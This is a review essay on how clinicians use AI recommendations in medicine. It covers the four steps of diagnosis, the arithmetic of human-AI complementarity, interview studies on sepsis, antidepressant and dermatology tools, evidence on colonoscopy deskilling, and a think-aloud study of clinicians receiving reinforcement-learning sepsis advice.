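# Clinicians and AI recommendations: recurring concerns, and the case for supporting the steps before a decision

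## AI recommendations in clinical decisions and the meaning of complementarity

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information, warnings or advice while they decide. Many newer systems use artificial intelligence (AI), often models that learn from the records or scans of past patients, and they usually give a finished answer, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a dose. The clinician accepts or rejects it and is responsible either way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) note in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* that such models often do well on benchmark data and then meet resistance in hospitals. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would improve the recommendation, some would have the software help with the work before a decision, and some would leave certain decisions to the AI. Comparing these proposals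 requires an account of where the software enters a decision and a standard for judging whether clinician and software together do better than either alone.

### One patient, four steps

A 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department short of breath, with a fast pulse and a sharp pain when he breathes in. His physician's work can be divided into four steps: generating hypotheses, gathering data, testing hypotheses and deciding. Zhang and colleagues took this division from a textbook by Sox, Higgins and Owens and used it to study the diagnosis of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

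His physician begins with hypotheses. Pneumonia, heart failure, or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot that blocks an artery of the lung) would each explain the symptoms. She then gathers data by ordering a chest X-ray and a D-dimer, a blood test for the fragments that a dissolving clot leaves behind. Next she tests the hypotheses against the results. The X-ray is clear, which counts against pneumonia. The D-dimer is high, so a clot remains possible but unproven, because infection or recent surgery can also raise the value. She then has to decide what to do. The clinicians in the sepsis study described three options at this step: treat, gather more information, or hold off and watch. She can start an anticoagulant (a drug that stops clots from growing but raises the risk of bleeding), order a CT scan of the lung arteries, or wait. If she orders the scan, she returns to gathering data.

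Psychologists call this loop the hypothetico-deductive method. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* traces it to studies in the 1970s, in which physicians and students thought aloud while they examined simulated patients. Students followed the same loop as experts, but the experts had better hypotheses. According to *Transforming clinical reasoning*, clinicians seldom calculate the probabilities that the method implies, and according to *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*, most diagnosis in primary care is intuitive pattern recognition. The four steps therefore describe the structure of the decision more than how clinicians think. They are most useful for harder cases, where the physician doesn't recognize a pattern and has to work the problem out.

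AI tools enter this map at different places. A risk score, such as a 70% probability of a clot, enters at the last step because it estimates what the physician is trying to determine. An alert is usually the same score with a threshold above which a warning appears on the screen. The sepsis alert that Zhang and colleagues examined works this way. A treatment recommendation ("start an anticoagulant, at this dose") also enters at the last step, but it goes further than the score because it specifies whether to treat, test or wait.

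A chatbot can inform different steps of a clinical decision, depending on what the physician asks. If she asks what could cause these symptoms in a man of 58, the answer informs her hypotheses. If she asks which test would best distinguish a clot from heart failure, it informs data gathering, and if she asks whether a clear X-ray rules out pneumonia, it informs hypothesis testing. If she pastes in the record and asks what the man has and what to give him, the answer serves the same purpose as the treatment recommendation.

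### Two kinds of support, two directions of reasoning

The term "recommendation-centric support", for tools that work at the last step, comes from *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025), a dissertation by a different researcher named Zhang, who worked mainly with airline pilots. It means AI support whose main output is a proposed final decision, which the user accepts or rejects. A tool remains in this class even if it adds an explanation (information about why the model produced its output) or shows how confident the model is, because the physician still receives a conclusion and has to judge it.

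Process-oriented support helps with the intermediate steps: forming hypotheses, gathering data and testing the hypotheses. For the breathless man, such a tool might show a letter from another hospital about knee surgery three weeks ago, rank the missing tests by how much each would narrow the possibilities, or mark a result that fits poorly with the leading hypothesis. The same statistical model could drive either kind of tool, so the difference is what the designers put on the screen and when. The label "recommendation-centric" can mislead a little, since "order a D-dimer" is a recommendation too, but it refers to tools that propose the final decision. Process-oriented support may even include such a proposal, and Zhang would place it late, when the physician already has a view for it to confirm or challenge.

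The concern about order is that it changes how the physician reasons. If the screen shows "pulmonary embolism, probable" before she has formed a view, she reasons backward, starting from the proposed decision and checking whether the evidence fits it. The pain, pulse and D-dimer all fit, but they would also fit some other illness, and she isn't required to think of one. In forward reasoning, she starts from the evidence and weighs a clot against pneumonia and heart failure before reaching a decision. Zhang argues that backward reasoning is error-prone and also adds work, because the physician has to review the AI's answer on top of doing her own task.

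The distinction between the two is not absolute. Some designers withhold the recommendation until users have entered their own answer. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Recommendations* that this also encourages forward reasoning, though users get no help during it.

### The bar for a team

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, set a demanding standard for any such tool. Complementarity is the condition in which human and AI together do better than the better of the two alone. For a clinician, in terms of accuracy:

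team accuracy > max(clinician alone, AI alone)

The "max" in this definition means that people working with the AI must be more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. Many earlier experiments had tested only whether people did better with the AI than without it, and Bansal and colleagues reviewed a set of them. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. The help added more than twenty points to human accuracy, but the AI alone was still the most accurate. Bansal and colleagues' own participants were crowd workers judging product reviews and answering law-school admission questions, so the definition can be applied to medicine more safely than any of their figures.

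*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) states the same condition in terms of loss, requiring the team's average loss to be strictly smaller than both the human's and the AI's. This version is more general because a loss can weigh errors differently. A missed clot and an unnecessary course of anticoagulants each count as one error when accuracy is measured, but few physicians would consider them equally serious.

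### A hundred cases

Suppose a clinician and an AI each answer the same yes/no question, such as "does this patient have a clot?", for 100 patients. Both are right on 70. Only the clinician is right on 10, only the AI on 15, and both are wrong on 5. The clinician alone scores 80 and the AI alone 85.

Each case has only two possible answers, so when the clinician and the AI are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer. They therefore agree on 75 cases (70 where both are right and 5 where both are wrong) and disagree on 25. If the clinician lets the agreed answers stand, the team's score is 70 plus the number of disagreements she settles correctly. The team can score at most 95, because nothing flags the 5 shared mistakes. If she always follows the AI, she settles 15 of the 25 disagreements correctly and the team scores 85, the same as the AI alone. The team does better than the AI only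 if she settles more than 15 of them correctly, or more than 60%.

She can go wrong in two ways. Overreliance is following the AI where her own judgment would have served better, and in this example it can happen on the 10 cases that only she had right. Underreliance is rejecting the AI where following it would have served better, and it can happen on the 15 that only the AI had right. Each such error takes one point off the ceiling:

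team score = 95 − overreliance errors − underreliance errors

Complementarity therefore requires fewer than 10 errors in total, counting both kinds. The table below shows the results of some ways of settling the disagreements. The last column gives concordance, which is agreement between her final decision and the AI's recommendation, whether or not either is right.

| How she settles the 25 disagreements | Settled correctly | Overreliance | Underreliance | Team score | Concordance |
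|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 10 | 0 | 15 | 80 | 75 |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 12.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 |
| Always follows the AI | 15 | 10 | 0 | 85 | 100 |
| Follows it on 20, badly chosen | 10 | 10 | 5 | 80 | 95 |
| Follows it on 20, well chosen | 20 | 5 | 0 | 90 | 95 |
| Settles every one correctly | 25 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 90 |

A clinician who settles disagreements with the AI by flipping a coin does better than she would alone, but worse than the AI. A study that compared her only with her unaided performance would report a success.

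Published studies count overreliance in different ways. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing methods. The traditional method, used in 10 of the studies, counts any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person's first answer was also wrong. By that count, always following the AI in the example produces 15 cases of overreliance. Another 10 studies looked only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's advice. That method gives 10 cases in the example, the same number as the definition used here.

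Zhang also takes from Fok and Weld a fair objection to grading reliance by outcome at all, which is that following a usually reliable adviser can be the right strategy even when the adviser is wrong. In the example, if nothing distinguishes the 10 cases from the 15 when she meets them, her best policy is to follow the AI every time, even though this would be counted as 10 errors of overreliance.

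### Trust, acceptance and concordance

Complementarity is separate from whether clinicians like the tool. Raees and Papangelis stress that trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. A person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Acceptance, meaning the willingness to use a tool or take its advice, does not show whether the advice was right. Even if every clinician in a hospital trusts and accepts a tool, the clinician-AI teams may still score 85, the same as the AI alone.

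Concordance is no better as a measure of success, though it looks more objective. In the table, two clinicians each follow the AI on 20 of the 25 disagreements. Both have a concordance of 95, but one team scores 80 and the other 90. The clinician who settles every disagreement correctly agrees with the AI less often than either. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas that separate these cases. The agreement fraction (decisions that match the AI's, divided by all decisions) is 95% for both clinicians, and the switch fraction (changes to the AI's answer, divided by initial disagreements) is 80% for both. Of these measures, only accuracy on the initial disagreements distinguishes the two. It is 40% for the clinician whose team scores 80 and 80% for the one whose team scores 90, and the break-even point is 60%.

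That last measure requires both the clinician's answer before she saw the AI's and the correct answer. A log of recommendations and final decisions contains neither. Most experiments therefore have people answer twice, before and after seeing the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did. The same number recruited novices rather than people with knowledge of the field, so their results may not apply to clinicians on a ward.

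### Where a gain can come from

To beat 85, the clinician must be able to tell the 10 cases from the 15. Hemmer and colleagues trace the differences between human and AI answers to two sources. One is information asymmetry, where the partners know different things. The AI in the example has the man's record, while the physician can also see that his left calf is swollen and hear that he just took a long flight. The other is capability asymmetry, where both have the same information but process it differently. A model may detect faint variations in a scan that a radiologist misses, and the radiologist may understand a cause that the model cannot represent.

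These differences matter more than the two accuracy scores. If the clinician is still right on 80 cases and the AI on 85, but all 15 of the AI's errors fall on patients she also gets wrong, then both are right on 80 cases, only the AI is right on 5, and the ceiling drops from 95 to 85. Even settling every disagreement correctly would then give no gain over the AI alone. If their errors never coincide, the ceiling is 100. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the general conditions on this overlap for complementarity and finds them stringent. On a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks, current models did not meet them unaided, and prompts meant to make the models' errors differ from people's helped little.

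A very accurate AI also leaves little room for complementarity. Suppose the AI is right on 98 of the 100 cases, and the clinician, still right on 80, is right on one of the AI's two errors. They now disagree on 20 cases, the AI is right on 19 of those, and the team beats the AI only if the clinician settles all 20 correctly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show more generally that complementarity is possible only if, as AI capability grows, the AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the human. In the model, the range of capability between those two points is narrower when the human's and the AI's information overlap more, and above that range the best course is to bypass the human.

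That leaves the 5 patients whom both get wrong. Hemmer and colleagues distinguish inherent gains, which come from picking the better of two existing answers, from collaborative gains, which arise only when the partners' exchange yields a correct answer neither had. Of the AI's 15 errors in the example, 10 could be corrected through inherent gains and 5 only through collaborative ones. They illustrate a collaborative gain with a radiologist who suspects a malignant growth and an AI that reports no growth. After seeing which region of the scan drove the AI's output and comparing it with the patient's history, she may conclude that the growth is benign. A yes/no question has no third answer to find, and a recommendation that matches the clinician's own mistake gives her no reason to look again, though a further test might. If the AI had pointed her to the CT scan before either of them settled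 on an answer, she could have got some of those 5 patients right, and the ceiling of 95 would no longer hold.

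## Concerns that recur in interviews with clinicians

A clinician working with an AI can do better than the AI alone only if the clinician reads and weighs its output. Clinicians stop using many tools before that point, and researchers have asked them why. Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed and interviewed intensive care and emergency staff (*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 2026), and Clark, Wragg and colleagues held group interviews about the explanations these staff would need (*Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, 2024). Micocci, Kettley-linsell and colleagues asked about a tool for managing sepsis (*Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*), and Düvel showed physicians software that recommends antibiotics for it (*An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy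 in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)*, 2025). Outside acute care, Jacobs, He and colleagues designed an antidepressant tool with primary-care clinicians (*Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, 2021), and Göndöcs and Dörfler asked dermatologists how they would use AI to diagnose melanoma (*AI in medical diagnosis*, 2024).

| Study | Setting | Participants | What they judged |
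|---|---|---|---|
| Darla and colleagues | Intensive and emergency care, Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 57 surveyed, 11 interviewed | Mock alerts and a written sepsis case |
| Clark and colleagues | Intensive care, one Bristol teaching hospital | 4 nurses, 3 resident doctors | Two patient descriptions, no tool |
| Micocci and colleagues | Intensive care, three London hospitals | 9 clinicians and nurses | Interview questions about a sepsis tool |
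| Düvel | Intensive care, three German hospitals | 19 physicians, then 3 focus groups | A weak pilot version, on five patient cases |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Primary care, one US academic medical centre | 10, then 8 (4 took part twice) | Two prototypes with an invented patient |
| Göndöcs and Dörfler | Dermatology, mostly one private clinic | 17 dermatologists | No tool |

The researchers interviewed 77 people in total, and hardly any of the tools they discussed were finished products. Only the six clinicians whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed about a sepsis alert were judging a tool in daily use. The participants were also volunteers, and some had ties to the researchers. Eleven of the 17 dermatologists work at the clinic where their interviewer is operational director. Several members of the Emory team belong to the trial whose alert they mocked up. In Germany, the project's partners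 in each hospital picked the candidates, and Düvel warns that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually open to technology. Most of these biases favour positive opinions, so the participants' criticisms deserve more weight than their praise.

Opinions can also change once people have something to use. The German physicians judged the new tool by their experience with older ones. One recalled heart-ultrasound software so good that the team let it take over, and another recalled a colonoscopy aid that was slower than the human. At Emory, clinicians who had used AI did not trust it detectably more or less for a stable patient than those who had not, but with 57 respondents, that comparison could have missed a large difference. Interviews like these are good at identifying concerns but poor at showing how common they are or whether they would persist after six months of use.

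### Advice that comes late or repeats what is known

The German physicians' main condition for using the software was that it give a clear recommendation faster than they could. In the pilot, it mostly recommended piperacillin/tazobactam, a broad-spectrum antibiotic combination that intensive care physicians know well, because that drug dominated the records on which the developers had trained the model. In one of the five cases, 16 of 19 physicians rejected the initial recommendation. In another, 18 of 19 rejected the revised recommendation for when laboratory findings were available. The physicians wanted help with drug combinations, rarely used antibiotics and unusual sources of infection, where they were less confident. Younger physicians tended to agree with the software more, which is worrying because it recommends a broad-spectrum drug too often, and heavy use of such drugs increases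 antibiotic resistance.

Several of the physicians also thought the help started too late. Physicians ask whether a patient has sepsis before they choose an antibiotic, and these physicians wanted support with that earlier question too.

Researchers at Emory took five clinicians (doctors and advanced practice providers) through the case of a 54-year-old man in septic shock. The clinicians were sceptical of AI for the first fluids and for antibiotics in an uncomplicated case, which standard protocols already cover. They were more receptive to it for later fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure and steroids. This seems to conflict with the wider Emory survey, in which respondents chose antibiotic selection more often than any other application (41 of 213 selections). Both results could be true if clinicians want help with antibiotics only in hard cases, but a sample of five is too small to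 establish that.

Whether advice is redundant depends on who receives it. The primary-care clinicians in Jacobs and colleagues' study said they knew little about antidepressants beyond the most commonly prescribed class, and they welcomed reminders that a psychiatrist might find obvious. None of the studies in the table measured whether advice arrived before or after clinicians reached the same conclusion unaided, so the complaint that it comes too late still rests on what clinicians remember and expect.

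### False alarms

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after too many false or useless ones. Much of the problem is arithmetic. If a share *p* of patients has the condition, and an alert fires for a share *s* of those patients and a share *f* of the rest, then

share of alerts that are correct = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When a condition is rare, even a good alert will often be wrong. Suppose 5% of a group of patients are developing sepsis, and an alert catches 80% of them and fires wrongly for 10% of the others. Among 100 patients, it fires on average for 4 who are developing sepsis and 9.5 who aren't, so about 70% of the alerts are false. A better model that halved the rate of wrong firing would help a good deal, but 54% of the alerts would still be false.

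Bad inputs make this worse. An emergency physician at Emory complained that much of the recorded vital-sign data is garbage, and a nurse warned that a model built on garbage would harm people. Darla and colleagues showed their 11 interviewees pairs of mock alerts. Ten preferred an opt-in version, which left them time to review the suggestion, over an opt-out one. Eight preferred the version that did not mention AI, and one physician who does AI research said that people were getting burnt out by the term. The two alerts in each pair differed in several ways, so it is impossible to tell which feature the participants liked.

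Some clinicians do not mind being interrupted by alerts. A Bristol nurse said that an alert about a previous admission or an infection status would be an aid to thinking, because staff miss such things in the rush of admitting a patient. A resident doctor there would take a second look after an alert but would not act on the alert alone. Both were talking about alerts that draw attention to a fact, which require less trust than alerts that give a diagnosis.

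### Missing bedside context

Intensive care units record a lot of data, but the Bristol staff still found it insufficient. One resident doctor said you have to stand at the end of the bed and look before deciding whether a patient can leave the unit. A delirious patient may have good readings but still need someone nearby constantly, and some patients' normal blood pressure differs from most people's. One nurse said a patient who has returned from the ward three or four times will wait longer for discharge than a first-time surgical patient with the same readings. The decision also depends on whether a suitable ward has a bed and how many staff it has that weekend.

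Developers can supply some of this. The German physicians struggled with cases that had no value for procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, and they wanted the model to account for the suspected site of infection. The primary-care clinicians wanted the antidepressant recommendations to account for pregnancy and suicidality. They also pointed out that the electronic record does not include patients' preferences, such as which side effects they would tolerate. Jacobs and colleagues responded with a second prototype, which participants liked. It let clinicians and patients add missing information by switching conditions such as fatigue on or off, and they could see the recommendations change without any change to the predictive model.

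The patient's appearance from the end of the bed is harder to capture, as is the breathless man's swollen calf. Clinicians reasonably cite this gap as a reason to distrust the tool, and it also gives them one of their best chances of being right where the AI is wrong.

### Opaque reasons

Only 27 of the 57 respondents at Emory agreed that AI provides reliable insights. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important, and 45 agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases their trust. The London staff likewise wanted a clear rationale for each result.

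Clinicians differ on what they would like to see. One of the Bristol doctors wanted the factors that support a discharge, and said that repeating the recommendation would reduce trust in the system. Others there wanted a short summary with the option to click for more detail. At Emory, seven of the 11 interviewees preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the study behind it. The dermatologists were less concerned with individual cases, and many accepted that it might be impossible to trace how a model reached a particular prediction. They asked who had designed the system, how it worked, what scientific proof supported it, and whether confirmed diagnoses were used to train it further.

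The antidepressant study presents the strongest case against explaining each prediction. In its first round, ten clinicians saw a chart of the items in a patient's record that had contributed most to a prediction. They found the chart unnecessary, and one couldn't see how it would change what to do. US primary care appointments average about 20 minutes, which leaves no time to decide for every patient whether to trust the software. These clinicians wanted to make that decision once, based on randomised trials, a medical society's endorsement or colleagues' experience.

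Clinicians became more curious when the software surprised them. In the second round, the prototype rated an apparently ordinary patient as being at high risk of dropping out of treatment. Participants wanted to know whether she would stop because of side effects or because the drug did not work. That is a question about causes, and the earlier charts had shown only correlations. Most of the clinicians who saw a surprising output abandoned it because they could not answer such questions. Jacobs and colleagues therefore propose explanations on demand that show where and why a recommendation departs from the usual guideline.

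### No indication of what to do next

The first antidepressant prototype displayed the probability that a patient would drop out of treatment early and the probability that she would stay on the same drug for at least three months. One clinician found the dropout score interesting but wondered what to do differently if it were high. Others said they could add counselling and behavioural therapy, adjust the dose more gently, or have someone from the clinic phone after two weeks instead of waiting six for an appointment. The second prototype displayed these steps for patients in the top quarter of risk, and participants recognised them as things they already did for patients who worried them.

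The other score had no such use, and some clinicians thought it could do harm. If the software labelled a patient stable, she might sit at home with side effects while everyone assumed she was fine.

This complaint suggests that clinicians don't simply want fewer recommendations. A bare risk score already leaves the decision to them, and these clinicians asked the software to go further. At Emory, 81% of respondents rated clear recommendations as highly important. The primary-care clinicians did, however, want to see all the suitable drugs side by side, and the second prototype showed them in a grid.

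The clinicians' approval is weak evidence that they would prescribe better. In an earlier experiment, members of the same research group found that AI recommendations did not make clinicians' antidepressant choices more accurate.

### Extra checking and documentation

In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) uses the term "verification work" for the mental and administrative effort of confirming, acknowledging or rejecting an AI's recommendation before acting. For example, when a tool flags a patient as likely to deteriorate, the nurse or doctor checks the underlying data, acknowledges the alert and records whether they agree, even if they had already assessed the patient and knew what to do. Modi's article is an opinion piece and contains no measurements, but interviewees raised parts of the same complaint. The German physicians expected to spend extra time documenting and justifying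 any departure from the software's advice. An Emory nurse predicted that people would avoid a tool that made them click more. Staff in Bristol were tired of the number of systems they already had to use.

Requiring clinicians to write a justification only when they disagree with the AI discourages them from disagreeing, whether or not they are right. This effect matters more than the time lost to writing. Modi argues that following the recommendation may then seem safer than using one's own judgment, even apart from the question of liability. Such a rule would raise concordance with the AI but might not improve decisions.

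The size of the burden is unclear. The Emory respondents rated not disrupting the workflow highest of six factors that would affect adoption, at 4.47 out of 5. But among the 22 who had used AI at work, only seven named workflow disruption as a barrier, while 12 named insufficient training and 12 named lack of trust. Many clinicians also expect AI to save time. At Emory, 36 of 57 agreed that it makes care more efficient, and one dermatologist imagined software that scans the whole body and points out the moles worth examining. These views are compatible because software that takes over a search saves the clinician time, even if software that offers a second judgment on a decision already made adds work.

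### Loss of authority

All 17 dermatologists said that the physician must make the final diagnosis and take responsibility for it, and 16 rejected the idea of an AI ever doing so. They spoke of the danger to patients and said that patients would not accept a diagnosis from a machine, although Göndöcs and Dörfler point out that nobody had asked the patients. They did not seem worried about their own jobs. Although they all wanted the physician to make the final diagnosis, one would remove a mole that looked harmless if the AI classified it as melanoma. An unnecessary excision does much less harm than a missed cancer, so in such cases the AI's classification would in effect determine the treatment.

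Clinicians wanted more control when more was at stake. At Emory, 43 of 57 respondents would trust AI for a stable ward patient, 27 for a deteriorating one, 25 for a critically ill patient, and 25 for an emergency patient without a diagnosis. Interviewees there insisted on being able to override the software. The London staff preferred suggestions that matched their own view, and turned to a colleague when they were uncertain. Their preference for agreement is understandable, but if they accept only the suggestions they already agree with, the AI cannot correct their mistakes.

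Some clinicians mainly objected to the tone. A nurse in Bristol thought colleagues would accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this". A resident doctor in the other group would treat a bad recommendation much as the team treats a colleague's bad suggestion, by noting it and respectfully ignoring it. The doctor did not expect a major problem with trust.

Another resident doctor was uncomfortable with the software recommending any action and preferred to see the data and decide. A list of options did not solve the problem, because after reading three options the doctor might no longer think of a fourth. The doctor also admitted to forgetting options without any software, so a list could lead some clinicians to consider more options and others fewer. Changing "should" to "could" makes it clear who decides, but does not change the order in which the clinician sees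 the evidence and the suggestions.

### Loss of skill

At Emory, 45 of the 57 respondents agreed that overreliance on AI puts patients at risk, and one intensive care physician said that physical examination skills were already declining with each generation of doctors. A dermatologist worried that young colleagues might trust the prediction more than their own judgment while that judgment was still developing. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills through overreliance on AI.

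Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues tested this concern in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025). They studied four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. For colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, they compared the adenoma detection rate in the three months before its introduction with the rate in the three months after. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

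Nineteen experienced endoscopists performed these 1,443 examinations. They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower in the later period.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found no direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI beyond this colonoscopy study, and it lists the study's weaknesses. The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the earlier or later period, and the two periods were short, fell in different seasons and may have contained different mixes of patients. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, adds that the doctors performed about twice as many colonoscopies after the software arrived, so they may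 have paid less attention to each.

The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů* reports that the detection rate in the later period was 25.3% when doctors used the software. That is better than the 22.4% without it, but worse than the 28.4% they achieved before they had any software. This makes the result harder to interpret, because randomised trials had led people to expect the software to raise detection above the old level. Perhaps the doctors had become less attentive in general. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas or the examinations were more hurried, in which case part of the six-point drop has nothing to do with skill. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí* reports that Romańczyk, one of the study's authors, has conceded that the team could not tell whether doctors saw less without the software or carried out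 the examination differently. The study did not test whether the effect wears off.

The Norwegian trial in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) is prospective, so it can deal with some of these problems. It includes endoscopists with different levels of experience, which matters because the Polish doctors were all experienced and the dermatologists were worried about beginners. Its outcome is the share of colonoscopies that find at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This is a stand-in for the adenoma rate, so the percentages are not directly comparable with adenoma rates.

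Even a confirmed loss of skill might not always matter. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, points out in Rosenbluth's article that new technology has made old skills obsolete before, and few doctors today could examine a heart without a stethoscope. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, replies that AI is different because its performance can drift as the world changes, and people must be able to notice when it does. His argument is strongest for tools whose errors clinicians are supposed to catch.

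The colonoscopy software also complicates the case against AI that gives finished answers. It draws a box around a possible growth to show the doctor where to look, and she does the rest of the examination. This is closer to helping her gather data than to proposing a treatment. If the software did weaken the doctors' ability to search on their own, moving AI support to an earlier step would not by itself protect their skills.

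### What a better model would and would not fix

If the German developers had complete records, built current guidelines into the model and made it far more accurate, it would no longer recommend broad-spectrum antibiotics by default, and many of the gaps in laboratory data would disappear. The same work on a sepsis alert would remove many of its false alarms. These are defects of the model, and the clinicians who complained about them might be content with a good recommendation.

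Greater accuracy would help less with surprising recommendations, because the primary-care clinicians tended to drop those that contradicted their expectations. A more accurate model would more often be right in these cases, so if the habit persisted, each rejection would be more likely to be a mistake. As models improve, it therefore becomes more important for hospitals to give clinicians a way to find out why a recommendation differs from their own judgment.

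Many complaints are about extra clicks, compulsory justifications, poor training and scores that come without a next step. These problems would remain even if every prediction were perfect, and they are not objections to being given an answer. Designers and hospital managers could deal with them and still keep a recommendation at the centre of the screen.

The remaining objection is to receiving a final answer at all, because it narrows what the clinician considers or replaces reasoning that she ought to practise. This objection has little explicit support in these interviews. The clearest statements come from one resident doctor in Bristol, and most of the Emory respondents wanted clear recommendations. Help with the earlier steps has much broader support. The German physicians wanted help recognising sepsis, the Bristol staff wanted trends and overlooked facts from the record, and a dermatologist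 wanted software that tracks how a mole changes over time. They mostly asked for these things in addition to a recommendation.

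## What clinicians do when an AI recommends

People often predict their own behaviour badly, so interviews can only suggest how clinicians would use a recommendation. A few experiments have given clinicians recommendations and recorded what they did. In the most detailed, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive care clinicians chose treatments for real patient cases from a hospital database. A working model gave them advice, and they thought aloud as they decided.

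### A model trained on past sepsis patients

All the patients had sepsis, and the clinicians had to decide on treatment with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Guidelines call for fluids first, typically about 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, and then vasopressors if the blood pressure stays low. The guidelines leave room for judgment, and practice varies a lot because nobody knows which doses are best for an individual patient.

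The advice came from the AI Clinician, a well-known model that Komorowski and colleagues developed and Sivaraman's team rebuilt with the records of 18,143 patients. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm works out which actions lead to the best eventual results. The developers divide each patient's stay into four-hour periods. A clustering algorithm then sorts every period into one of 750 states, each a group of patients with similar vital signs and laboratory results. There are 25 possible actions, made up of five levels of fluid combined with five levels of vasopressor. From what happened to past patients, the algorithm estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*, where survival earns a reward and death a penalty. The advice is the action with the highest value:

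recommended action in state *s* = the action *a* with the largest *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Researchers cannot observe how past patients would have fared on this advice. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore estimated the model's value from patients outside the training data. They averaged those patients' rewards and gave more weight to the patients whose doctors happened to act as the model would have:

estimated value = Σ *wᵢRᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

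Here *Rᵢ* is the reward for patient *i*, and the weight *wᵢ* is larger when the patient's actual treatment was closer to the model's advice. The model scored 83.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, in line with the original. This kind of estimate is least reliable where the advice is unusual, because few past patients received the recommended treatment. The study therefore can't show whether a clinician who rejected the advice was right or wrong.

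### Four displays and four patterns of use

Each clinician treated four patients, the first without AI. For the second, the screen showed a short written recommendation. For the third, it also showed a chart of the five measurements that had contributed most to the patient's classification. For the fourth, a ranking of five treatments by estimated value replaced the chart, with colours showing how often past clinicians had chosen each one. The clinicians then chose whether to raise, lower or maintain the fluids and the vasopressor.

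Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups by how they talked about the advice. Those who ignored it made every decision themselves. Those who negotiated weighed the parts of the recommendation separately. Those who considered it either accepted all of it or set it aside, and those who relied on it accepted at least part of it every time.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions with AI | Not influenced | Accepted in part | Accepted in full |
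|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Rely | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 24 | 72 | 45 | 15 | 12 |

Half of the clinicians negotiated, which surprised the researchers. One was going to follow a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and decided to give some as well. Another agreed with the advice in general but wanted to give fluids first and add the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient didn't respond. A third already agreed with the plan and was happy to use the AI's exact dose, because that left one fewer decision to make. The negotiators rated the usefulness of the recommendations at 4.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.8 for the other clinicians.

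The clinicians who ignored the advice were usually sure of their plan before they read it, but some were less confident afterwards. One said the recommendation had prompted more thought about starting a vasopressor, but still gave the fluids. The three who considered the advice took it when they were unsure and otherwise dismissed it. Seniority did not seem to explain the differences, since both clinicians who relied on the AI were attending physicians, the most senior grade, and so were five of the seven who ignored it.

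Some of the resistance came from how the developers had divided up the treatments. One fluid level was 75 millilitres over four hours, which a participant compared to sprinkling water on the patient. Four hours was also too long for clinicians who would normally give an unstable patient fluids and check the effect within an hour or two. Eight participants expected the AI to follow the guidelines and grew sceptical when it recommended a vasopressor first. That expectation is a problem for a model meant to improve on usual practice.

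### Explanations changed opinions more than decisions

Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on the seven-point scale when the screen showed the chart of measurements than when it showed the recommendation alone. They also rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. Their confidence in the treatments they chose did not differ significantly between displays. They rated cases 1.08 points harder with the ranking of treatments than with no AI.

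One participant had assumed that a recommendation depended on the pressure in the large veins near the heart, but the chart listed a change in blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function. The participant spent extra effort trying to work out why. The answer wasn't in the chart, which showed only why the model had put the patient in a particular state, not why that state called for fluids or a vasopressor.

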